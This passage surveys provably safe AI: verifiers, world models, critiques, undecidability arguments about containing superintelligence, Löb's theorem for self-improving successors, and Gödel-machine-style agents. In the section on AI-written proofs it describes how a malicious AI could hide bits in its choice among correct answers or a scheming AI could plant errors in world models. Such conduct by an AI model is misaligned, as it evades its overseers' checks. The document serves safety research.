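Without a world model, an engineer can verify how a program's outputs relate to its inputs, for example that it always returns a list in alphabetical order, but not how those outputs affect the world.

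The system must be able, at least in principle, to satisfy the safety specification completely, so that it has no incentive to keep going once it has done so. "Keep the chance of a collision on this trip below one in a million" meets this requirement, but "Make as many paperclips as possible" does not, because there are always more to make.

The verifier produces evidence that the system satisfies the specification if the world model is right. At best, this evidence is a proof that other people can check. It may instead be a proved upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that is guaranteed to approach the right answer with more computation.

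For a driverless car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a world model made up of driving scenarios that describe the other vehicles, people, road and weather. The specification is a rulebook in which some rules take priority over others. While the car drives, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over, which only has to satisfy a smaller set of core rules. The specification concerns where the whole car goes rather than what its camera software reports, so nobody has to define mathematically which patterns of pixels count as a pedestrian.

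People are the hardest part of such a world to describe. An accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to an AGI, and probably one that nobody could understand. The paper suggests listing a range of things people might do and requiring the system to be safe whichever they choose. The lift engineer did this when she allowed for passengers pressing the buttons in any order, which was feasible because a lift has few buttons.

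Each component can be more or less rigorous, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can read | Causal models, often machine-learned, that experts test or fully audit | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law; at the top, a specification that must hold in every possible world |
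| Specification (0–7) | None, human judges' impressions, or written instructions that a black-box AI interprets | Formal rules for limited properties, or rules that use learned concepts | Formal rules for comprehensive safety; at the top, everything humans might want in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | None, or various kinds of test | Automated searches for failures, some of which would cover every input if they ran for ever | A search with known coverage after a limited time, a proved bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that people can read |

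The ranking ignores feasibility. A specification at the top level would solve the problem Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition was meant to solve, but nobody knows how to write one. The paper requires a verifier at level 8 or above. A search that would eventually try every input gives little assurance before it finishes, unless someone can work out how much of the search remains.

A high level in one component doesn't make up for a low level in another. An engineer who proves that an AI never causes an accident in a trained simulator can be certain only about the simulator. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for extending such a proof to the real world. If the simulator has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in the world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps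 and 37% for 1,000. The proof doesn't establish the value of ε, so someone has to justify it separately.

### Verifying a small neural network

The most direct way to apply these ideas to modern AI would be to prove something about a trained network. A very small one shows how this works. Suppose two sensors give readings x₁ and x₂, from which a network computes

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

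ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. A safety valve stays open as long as y is positive. The engineer wants to prove that it stays open whenever x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3. She can't test all of the infinitely many pairs, so she works out the lowest and highest values each part of the formula could have.

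| Quantity | x₁ from 0.4 to 0.6, x₂ from 0.1 to 0.3 | x₁ from 0.4 to 0.7, x₂ from 0.1 to 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.6 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 1 | −0.5 to −0.1 | −0.5 to 0.05 |
| 2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |
| y | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.05 to 0.6 |

In the narrower range, y is at least 0.1, which proves that the valve stays open. In the wider range, the same method gives a lower limit of −0.05, so the proof fails. But the valve stays open there too, because the true minimum of y is 0.05. The method's limit is too low because it subtracts the largest value of the second term from the smallest value of the first. The first term is smallest when x₁ is 0.4 and the second is largest when x₁ is 0.7, and x₁ can't have both values at once.

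She can fix the proof by splitting it into two cases. If x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, the second term is 0 and y equals x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.05. If x₁ + x₂ is more than 1, y equals 2 − x₁ − 3x₂, which is at least 0.25. So y is positive in both cases.

This took two cases because one ReLU could be either on or off. With 100 such ReLUs, there could be 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. Much of the research on neural-network verification tries to avoid this growth by tracking how quantities depend on each other, or by splitting only the cases that matter. A looser method is faster but more often fails to verify networks that are actually safe.

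### What people have verified

Conventional software offers the best examples of verification on a useful scale. The seL4 microkernel is the small core of an operating system, which controls what each program may do with the computer's memory and devices. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and his colleagues reported a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code met their specification. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Klein's team assumed that the hardware, the compiler and a few hundred lines of low-level code worked correctly.

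A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, and a faulty compiler can introduce errors into a program already proved correct. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the translated program behaves as the original does. Xavier Leroy, who led the work, reported in 2009 that it had taken about 42,000 lines of code in the proof assistant Coq and three person-years.

Researchers have held a yearly competition for tools that verify neural networks, with a shared set of problems and a time limit. A typical problem is to prove that small changes to an image can't change the label a network gives it. One of the largest networks in the 2022 competition was an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Developers of the leading models now seldom publish their sizes, but GPT-3, the language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion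 parameters, over a thousand times as many as the classifier.

Besides size, another difficulty is that some properties are hard to specify. "The label stays the same" is easy to write as a formula, but it is harder to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. As Dalrymple and colleagues explain, that specification would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person's circumstances. The alternative is to require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but that would depend on having a reliable way to find out what a network believes.

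Supporters of guaranteed safe AI largely accept that they can't verify today's large networks directly. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds called the networks' internal values completely intractable to reason about. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, mostly agreed in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), and replied that the approach doesn't seek guarantees about large models. Its supporters want to place a gatekeeper between the network and the world. The network can compute anything, but the gatekeeper lets an output through only if it comes with a proof that the output meets the specification.

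### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the boldest case for relying on such a gatekeeper, and its subtitle calls provably safe systems the only path to controllable AGI. Its argument starts from the fact that no machine, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. An AI can't get around such a mathematical limit by persuasion, bribery or blackmail, as it might with a guard.

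Proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding one can require an enormous search. A computer can check a proof just by confirming that each step follows the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for the proof language Metamath that takes time proportional to the length of the proof and is 300 lines long, which is short enough for people to inspect very carefully.

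People therefore don't have to trust whoever found the proof. They can ask a powerful AI of unknown motives to write a program and a proof that the program meets their specification. If the proof passes the checker, they can use the program even if the AI is hostile. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof but not the checker.

They then argue that AI will soon be able to find the proofs people need. Its methods had already transformed other enormous searches, such as those in chess and Go. It can also shrink the search by breaking a proof into parts. A 40-symbol proof with two possibilities for each symbol has about a trillion candidates, while two separate 20-symbol proofs have about two million in total.

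The program that comes with the proof will usually be ordinary software rather than a neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro think networks are powerful because they learn well, and that ordinary software could do what a network has learned just as efficiently. An AI could write that software, or researchers might be able to extract the network's learned method through mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. Tegmark describes a toy example in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. A network learned to add, an automated tool turned its method into a Python program, and a proof in the verification language Dafny showed that the program adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

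Addition already had a precise definition, but it is much less clear that everything useful in a large network has a compact equivalent. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that the first way of getting software may not work until an AI reaches the level of AGI, when it may be too late, because humans are the only species that can turn much of their own know-how into explicit rules.

Finally, something has to stop people from running programs without proofs. Proof-carrying code, which comes from George Necula's 1998 thesis, is software that includes a proof of its own compliance. Tegmark and Omohundro would combine it with "provably compliant hardware", such as a processor that runs only proof-carrying code. Secure chips would control dangerous equipment in a similar way and erase their cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with them. To release an engineered virus, terrorists would then have to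 get past the design software, the processors running it, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones, none of which would operate without a proof of safety. This would require every maker of powerful hardware in the world to follow common standards.

Hardware also matters because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the equipment. In some memory chips, for instance, reading one row of cells over and over can change the data in the next row. The proof about the software was still valid, but it assumed that memory keeps what the program puts there. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want proofs that extend down to the chips and sensors, and they list a practical theory of provably compliant hardware among the unsolved problems.

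Their claim that this is the only safe path rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, they argue, a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, and a capable enough enemy may find it. This is reasonable as a claim about which proofs exist. But people act on the proofs they have found, and even the shortest proof may be far too long for anyone to find. The axioms may also allow events that never happen in reality. In the valve example with the wider range, the first attempt at a proof failed even though y never reaches zero. So the lack of a proof is a reason for caution but doesn't show that a system is unsafe. There are separate difficulties from undecidability, which rules out any method that settles every question about every program,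 and from Löb's theorem, which limits what a system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs.

### Proofs written by AI

Tegmark and Omohundro's forecast about theorem proving has held up well. They reported that an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of a set of Metamath theorems in 2020 and that one from Meta proved 82.6% in 2022. By early 2025, according to Ammann, the best score on miniF2F, a set of formalised mathematics problems at roughly competition level, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year.

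Several groups have worked on AI that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. A mathematician doesn't need to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, but she still has to confirm that the formal statement is the one she meant. Experts can usually do this for an established conjecture by comparing the formal statement with the version they know, but for a new program there may be no earlier statement to compare it with.

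Dalrymple and colleagues describe how an AI could learn to translate between informal and formal mathematics, following a 2020 proposal by Christian Szegedy. One model turns ordinary mathematical text into formal statements, and another tries to prove them. If a formal statement can be proved and helps prove other statements in the way the original does, the system treats the translation as correct and trains on it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the prover would be fairly safe to train because it needs no contact with the outside world beyond a library of mathematics and computer science. But usefulness is only evidence that a translation is right, because a provable and useful statement can still differ slightly from the original.

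For software, the equivalent of translation is writing the specification. Some specifications are easy to state. If an AI converts a program from C to Rust, the new program should do what the old one did, without certain kinds of security flaw. Tegmark and Omohundro give another example, that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They want to start with problems like these and keep people in charge of the specification while AI helps them make it complete. For example, an AI could look for situations where two proposed specifications lead to different results and ask people which they prefer.

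Ammann expects AI to help build world models too, but she doesn't want to automate the work fully, because a mistaken or scheming AI could build errors into the model. This limits how much AI can speed up proofs. Better theorem provers remove much of the labour that seL4 required, but people still have to read and understand the world model the proofs depend on.

A malicious AI might also exploit its freedom to choose among correct answers. If 1,024 programs satisfy a specification, the AI can convey ten bits of information through its choice, or pick one with a harmful effect that the specification doesn't cover. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is unique. The AI can then either give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical problems have only one acceptable answer, and she allows a weaker rule that limits how much information the choice can convey.

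### From the model to the physical world

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) focuses on the part of the problem that theorem provers don't solve. Ammann quotes his objections at length before answering them. His main objection is that a proof covers only a simplified and uncertain description of the physical world, as with the lift. For example, engineers formally verified the design of a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars. According to Dickson, they proved that its software would run as designed but nothing about the landing, and a defective transistor could still have made the computer fail.

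Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that a model can be inexact and still support a true conclusion. It may specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without predicting the exact temperature. The model must include everything that could really happen, but it can also include things that couldn't. Specialists call this a sound overapproximation. The limits for y in the valve example are one, since −0.05 to 0.6 contains every value y can have. The drawback is that an overapproximation can be too wide to prove what the engineer wants, as those limits were.

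The main dispute is whether anyone can make such a model of a complicated physical system both sound and narrow enough to be useful. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its developers modelled the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. But she acknowledges that they had not proved any limit on the error, so the model was a good approximation but not a sound one. A critic who had been offered co-authorship of the 2024 paper replied that it was "risible" to claim that useful sound models are feasible.

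Monitoring a system while it runs is useful even with a guarantee, if the guarantee depends on an assumption about the world. The monitor can check the assumption continually and switch to a backup when the assumption fails. For example, the lift engineer could add a second door sensor without giving up her proof. The same critic approved of monitoring, but was too harsh in thinking it pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee.

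Dickson also argued that an accurate forecast needs detailed measurements of the initial conditions, which are often the most difficult to obtain. Ammann replies that this is true of exact predictions but not of limits. For example, knowing that a tank is at most half full can be enough to show that it won't overflow. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of Dickson's point, however. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone, so people would have to infer them from data.

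Dalrymple and colleagues give two responses to the general complaint that the world is too complex to model. The first is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and their method at least makes them explicit. The second is that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate models must be possible. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the attacker might try. An AI's knowledge of the world may also be in a form that people can't inspect.

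Tegmark and Omohundro write of failure rates of zero, which Dickson took supporters of the approach to be promising, but Ammann does not. She distinguishes a proof that two subsystems never run at the same time from a proof that a temperature has at most a 1% chance of exceeding its limit. The second kind of proof is useful for a machine that faces only accidents, but it may offer little protection against an attacker. A defence that fails independently in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a hundred attempts, and a clever attacker would look for the attempts most likely to succeed.

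Dickson thinks even a sound guarantee would cover only short periods, but Ammann thinks that may be enough. In one design, an advanced AI controls a system while a simple, trusted controller stands by. The verifier checks only whether the trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety after the next two steps. If it couldn't, the trusted controller takes over immediately. This suits electrical grids and chemical plants, which have a safe state to return to. It is less help when the AI's output is a document that has already been published or a strand of DNA that has already been sent out.

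Tegmark and Omohundro proposed DNA synthesis machines that require a proof of safety. Dickson objected that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating the human body. Ammann thinks a much smaller calculation would do. It would check whether each protein in the virus could help it enter human cells through each protein on their surface. If no viral protein could, the virus can't infect people. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would err on the safe side. Hatfield-Dodds called biological proposals of this kind wildly beyond the state of the art, partly because they involve quantum chemistry. Even if the calculation were possible, it would not cover DNA that codes for a poison, which can harm people without infecting them.

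In a comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro said that he and Tegmark meant for a biosafety board to list the permitted sequences, and had never meant for a machine to work out which ones are safe. The proof would show only that the machine can't make any sequence that isn't on the list. This is far more feasible, since comparing a sequence with a list is an ordinary computation. But the safety of what the machine makes then depends on the board's judgement, which the proof doesn't cover.

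Someone who receives a proof about a machine must also know that it describes the machine in front of them, not a similar one with a hidden fault. Dickson expected this to require continuous physical inspection. Ammann suggests cryptographic signatures that tie the proof to a particular system, and agrees that the signatures help only if nobody has tampered with the hardware.

Ammann recommends the approach for fields that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic, such as electrical grids, supply chains and some kinds of research, and she expects an early benefit from software that attackers can't break into. She does not recommend it for chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation. The critic who declined to join the 2024 paper complained that supporters talk about closed, well-understood fields when they argue that guarantees are feasible,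 but about powerful general AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Ammann answers that many narrow applications, each with its own model and specification, could together provide much of what people want from a general system while the AI that helps produce them stays contained.

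## Arguments that no guarantee is possible

Dickson's objections concerned the gap between a model and the physical world. Other critics think that no guarantee about a highly intelligent machine is possible, even with a perfect model. Some rely on theorems about what one program can determine about another, and others on a theorem about what a machine can prove about its successor. Goertzel, who had sketched his own provable AGI, had more practical doubts.

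### Undecidability and Rice's theorem

In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Computer scientists call a question undecidable when no single method answers it correctly in every case. In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice showed that it is undecidable whether a program has a given property if that property depends only on the program's behaviour, not on how it is written, and some programs have the property while others lack it. "Never gives a harmful instruction" is such a property, given a definition of "harmful".

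Suppose a program controls a heater, and a checker has to determine whether the program will ever set the heater above 25 degrees. The program sets it to 20, then searches the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes. If it finds one, it sets the heater to 90. The answer depends on whether such a number exists. Goldbach's conjecture is that none does, and mathematicians have been trying to settle it since 1742. A checker that worked for every program would have to settle this question and any other that someone could build into a program in the same way.

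*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) used Turing's result to argue that nobody can reliably contain an AI far more intelligent than any human. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the argument in 2021. Suppose a function called Harm could correctly determine, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people. For any program T, we could then write a new program that runs T in isolation and, if T stops, carries out a harmful instruction. The new program harms people if and only if T stops, so anyone with Harm could find out whether T stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every program, so Harm can't exist.

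To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can simulate any other program and that it has at least one instruction that harms people. They conclude that no program can compute whether to let it act.

This doesn't follow. A machine that can run every program isn't itself an arbitrary program, and its designers may know a great deal about it. The proof depends on a case like this, because it assumes that running T is harmless whatever T does, since T has no contact with the outside world. Similarly, a sandbox that blocks the harmful instruction can run any program, and its designers can prove that it never carries the instruction out. Alfonseca and colleagues also use a very strict definition of containment, in which the containing program must stop the machine when it would do harm and allow it to act in every other case. A gatekeeper that rejects whatever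 it can't prove safe would not meet this definition, because it would block some harmless actions, but it would still prevent the harm.

An engineer could make the heater safe in this way without understanding the program that controls it. She adds a few lines of code between the program and the heater. These lines let the program run for a million steps, then pass on its latest setting if that is between 15 and 25 degrees, and otherwise send 20. She can prove from these lines alone that they never set the heater above 25. She hasn't learned anything about Goldbach's conjecture, and the proof would still hold if she swapped in a different program.

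Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but say that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change can't be restricted in that way. They may be right. The heater has a single output with an obvious safe range, while nobody knows the safe range for advice to a government during an epidemic. But the difficulty there is writing a specification, which would be hard even if Rice's theorem were false.

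They also point to a much simpler undecidable problem, finding the "busy beaver", the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping. When they wrote, researchers had a record-holder from 1989 among programs with five internal states, but could not rule out about 40 others. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases with a proof in Coq, the proof assistant Leroy used for his compiler. So people can sometimes solve a particular case of an undecidable problem, although this one took decades and programs with six states are far harder.

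### Machines built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no checker can work for every AI. They illustrate this with an AI that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. They conclude that engineers should build AI from operations with proven properties instead of verifying whatever training produces. Combining a finite set of these operations in ways that preserve the properties is enough to build infinitely many systems that also have them.

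They care most about halting. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always halts, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input. If the input is L bits long, someone could in principle run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and check each output with a "judge" function. Whether every output passes is therefore decidable, but checking them all is impractical. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, which allows about 10²³⁶ different images. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge while the network is in use and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless default, much like the engineer's extra lines for the heater.

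Loops can undo this guarantee. Developers make a chatbot stop by limiting the length of its answer, but an agent built around the chatbot may never stop if it keeps acting until it determines that the job is finished. Melo and colleagues suggest either a counter that forces the system into a final state after a fixed number of steps, or a penalty in its objective that grows until it outweighs any reward. The counter is the better protection because it works whatever the machine's objective, whereas a growing penalty only gives the machine an incentive to stop. Neither would catch a series of instructions that are harmless individually but dangerous together, because the judge approves only one output at a time. The judge would have to evaluate the whole series.

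The paper's title overstates its result. Melo and colleagues say that halting makes alignment decidable, which is different from making a system aligned. They also say that they restate established theorems and add no experiments. Alignment is decidable only if the length of the input is limited. They also assume that somebody has already written the judge, so the problem of specifying what people want remains unsolved.

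### Yampolskiy's case against control

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, asks in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) whether people can stay safely in control of a superintelligence that improves itself. He argues that partial safety isn't enough when humanity's existence is at stake. He distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

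| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop |
| Delegated | Doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because the passenger needs exercise |

His argument against explicit control is a paradox. A machine ordered to "Disobey!" can't obey without disobeying. This shows that no machine can carry out every possible order. But a designer doesn't need a machine that can, and could still try to guarantee that it obeys every order to shut down.

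Under delegated control, people are no longer in charge. Yampolskiy's example is Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. Yampolskiy thinks it would give power to a hypothetical later humanity whose values are foreign to ours and might include a belief that nobody should be born. This is a serious objection to that goal, but it isn't evidence that it's impossible to prove a machine pursues a better one. Yampolskiy regards the other two kinds of control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control.

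Yampolskiy also poses a dilemma about malicious users. If they can command the AI, it is dangerous, and if they can't, everyone else loses some freedom to use it too. This is true, but people accept such losses with other technology. A DNA synthesis machine designed not to make smallpox restricts all its owners, but few of them would mind. Yampolskiy also allows that a system balanced between safety and control could be very beneficial and carry only a limited risk.

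In discussing Rice's theorem, Yampolskiy concedes that researchers are right in theory to say they can design a safe AI instead of testing an arbitrary one. He quotes Russell, who says people would have almost no chance of controlling a superintelligence that arrived from outer space, but that they don't face that task. Yampolskiy replies that in practice they probably will. He estimates that about 1% of researchers work on safety, since a leading machine-learning conference may attract 10,000 people and its safety workshop 100. If safety researchers are ten times as productive as their colleagues, they have about a 9% chance of building the first AGI, which leaves a 91% chance that the world will have to deal with an "arbitrary" one.

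The number deserves little weight, because workshop attendance is a poor measure of who will build AGI. Even a careless team's network is also not arbitrary in Rice's sense, because it has a known structure. His underlying prediction has held up better. The companies that build today's leading systems did not design them to allow proofs about their behaviour, so showing that a provable AGI is possible doesn't show that anyone will build one.

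### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

The arguments so far concern a program that does not change. An AI that builds a better version of itself has to decide whether to trust the new version, and a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this surprisingly difficult.

Suppose an AI takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a more capable successor that will follow the same rule and use the same system. It can't examine all the successor's future actions in advance, since it wants a successor that will think of things it hasn't. It therefore needs a general argument. It knows that the successor will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe, so it tries to prove this in T:

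If T proves "b is safe", then b is safe.

Anyone who trusts T believes that if T proves P, then P is true. But by Löb's theorem, if T is at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic, it can prove this about P only when it can already prove P. The first AI could therefore complete its general argument only if T already proved that every possible action is safe, including the dangerous ones, which would make T useless as a test of safety.

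The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Assume that T proves "if T proves P, then P". Using a technique of Kurt Gödel's, construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then P". The reasoning then goes as follows, and T itself can carry out each step:

1. Suppose T proves S. T can then also prove that it proves S, because it can check the proof.
2. From S and the fact that T proves S, T can derive P. So if T proves S, T proves P.
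3. By the assumption, if T proves P, then P is true. So if T proves S, then P is true.
4. That conclusion is equivalent to S, so T has now proved S. By step 2, T proves P.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modifying AI in 2013, the year after the exchanges with Goertzel and Wang. The announcement of their draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes "tiling" agents, which approve building agents very similar to themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats. The difficulty extends beyond AIs that search for proofs in arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can reason about self-referential sentences, and offers two alternatives that avoid the problem.

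The first AI can get around this obstacle by using a stronger formal system than T, the system its successor uses. The stronger system can prove that T is trustworthy, so the AI can approve the successor. But that successor can approve only a version that uses a system weaker than T. Each generation can therefore prove less than the one before, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement.

Another option is to let the successor think but not act. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests this. In practice, it would mean limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. If the successor provides a complete proof that b is safe, the original AI can check each step and reach the conclusion itself, without having to trust proofs in general that it hasn't seen. Tegmark and Omohundro's small proof checker works in much the same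 way. The drawback is that the part that authorises actions can never improve, and no action can happen until that part approves it.

An AI could also accept less than certainty. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. The remaining risk builds up with each replacement, as it does with repeated attacks on an imperfect defence. To keep the total risk below 1% for ever, the designers could allow a 0.5% risk for the first replacement, 0.25% for the next, and so on, but each replacement would need evidence twice as good as the last.

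Löb's theorem is about proof, so it doesn't directly restrict an agent that reasons with probabilities. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't yet been proved or disproved. They showed that the method eventually relies on its own later probabilities. Given the information that it will later assign a statement a probability above 90%, it now assigns the statement a probability of roughly 90% or more. But there is no useful limit on how long it takes to reach this point, and the method is far too slow for practical use. The result also concerns a system's beliefs, and an agent needs further reasons to approve its successor's actions.

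*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) partly supplies those reasons. It credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoners, though he had no positive result about successors. The paper sketches basic results for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen in advance.

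The obstacle is also less serious for people than for the machine. Mathematicians who believe that T proves only true things can assume this and prove that any sequence of AIs will act safely as long as each acts only on proofs in T. No AI in the sequence can prove this within T, but the designers could permit each one to create successors that follow the same rule. The guarantee would then depend on T being sound and on every rewrite preserving the rule.

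### Gödel machines

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, an AI that has a program for solving problems and a search for proofs about its own code. It may rewrite any of that code, including the proof search, but only after proving that the rewrite would increase its expected utility. To rewrite the proof search, it would have to prove that later rewrites will also be good, which brings up Löb's theorem again. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), it wasn't feasible to implement a self-rewriting system like this until researchers had AI agents based on large language models.

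Such systems now exist, but they don't require proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, say that it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI would improve it. For example, a new testing tool might help a programming agent or confuse it, depending on the model's training and the task. Their system therefore makes the change and tests the result.

The system starts with one programming agent, which consists of a language model and tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system chooses an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have produced few new versions. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive even if it is worse than its parent, because a later version may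 build on it. The language model and the rules for choosing agents and maintaining the archive never change.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. The run took about two weeks. Among other things, the agents had learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to try several solutions and have a model choose the best. When Zhang and colleagues used the same agent to make every change, progress soon slowed. When they removed the archive and always built on the latest version, one bad change made later improvement harder.

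The results on Polyglot, a second set of programming problems, show a weakness of using tests to choose improvements. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 problems used during the search but 30.7% on the full set, while the original agent scored about 14% on both. Part of the apparent gain probably came from selecting versions that happened to do well on those 50 problems. Most of the gain was real, however, and carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the original agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the improved one scored 59.5%.

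These scores don't measure whether the agents are safe. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could increase misalignment from one generation to the next. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, recorded every change, and found no harmful behaviour. Leaving safety out of the original Gödel machine's utility function would do as much damage, because the machine would prove that its changes increased the wrong quantity.

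Some related systems have fewer fixed parts. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which approximates Schmidhuber's ideal by guiding its search according to how productive all of an agent's descendants are. Better approximations may produce better agents, but they still lack the proof that the ideal requires. As more of the system becomes editable, a designer also has fewer fixed parts to prove something about once and rely on afterwards.

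### Goertzel's doubts and his GOLEM design

In March 2010, seven months before his essay about the "Scary Idea", Goertzel proposed GOLEM ("Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-architecture"), a self-improving AGI with a fixed outer structure. In *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (2010), he conjectured that someone could prove GOLEM "steadfast", meaning that it would keep pursuing the same goals as it became more intelligent. The title refers to a friend's joke that such a machine needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch it and remind it of its original goals.

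The parent is the Goal Evaluator, which scores possible future worlds by how well they fulfil the goal. A Predictor estimates how likely a program is to bring about each world. A Searcher looks for better programs, including better Predictors and better versions of itself, and a Tester checks how well each Predictor would have forecast the past. A fixed "metaprogram" then gives control to whichever program has the highest expected score. The goal also includes preserving this arrangement.

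Goertzel thought the proof would need to assume that the Goal Evaluator works correctly and that nobody tampers with the hardware. He never completed the proof, and described the theorems he had sketched as "pretty weak". Abram Demski, later a co-author of *Understanding Trust*, asked whether the evaluator could be a narrow AI. If improving the evaluator required an AGI, that AGI would need an evaluator too, and so on. Goertzel revised the design so that the Searcher could look for faster programs that imitate the evaluator. But he still thought the hardest problem was building an evaluator that could adapt its goals to a changing world without losing their spirit.

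GOLEM has more in common with the Darwin Gödel Machine than with Schmidhuber's design, since GOLEM and the Darwin Gödel Machine both keep an outer loop fixed and use evidence to choose the programs inside it. A proof about GOLEM's loop would show that the system keeps trying to achieve its goal, but not that its predictions are accurate, because a Predictor that fits the past may fail in new situations. In March, Goertzel called the approach "not extraordinarily impractical", since OpenCog could provide the first Predictor and Searcher. By October, he considered it closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the Singularity Institute had published, but "horribly computationally inefficient".

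His October essay for IEET gave several reasons for doubting that anyone could do much better. One was that a proof about a real computer depends on current physical theory, and may become irrelevant when physicists revise that theory. He also imagined aliens waiting to eat humanity once it reaches an IQ of 333, a possibility that no formal proof could rule out.

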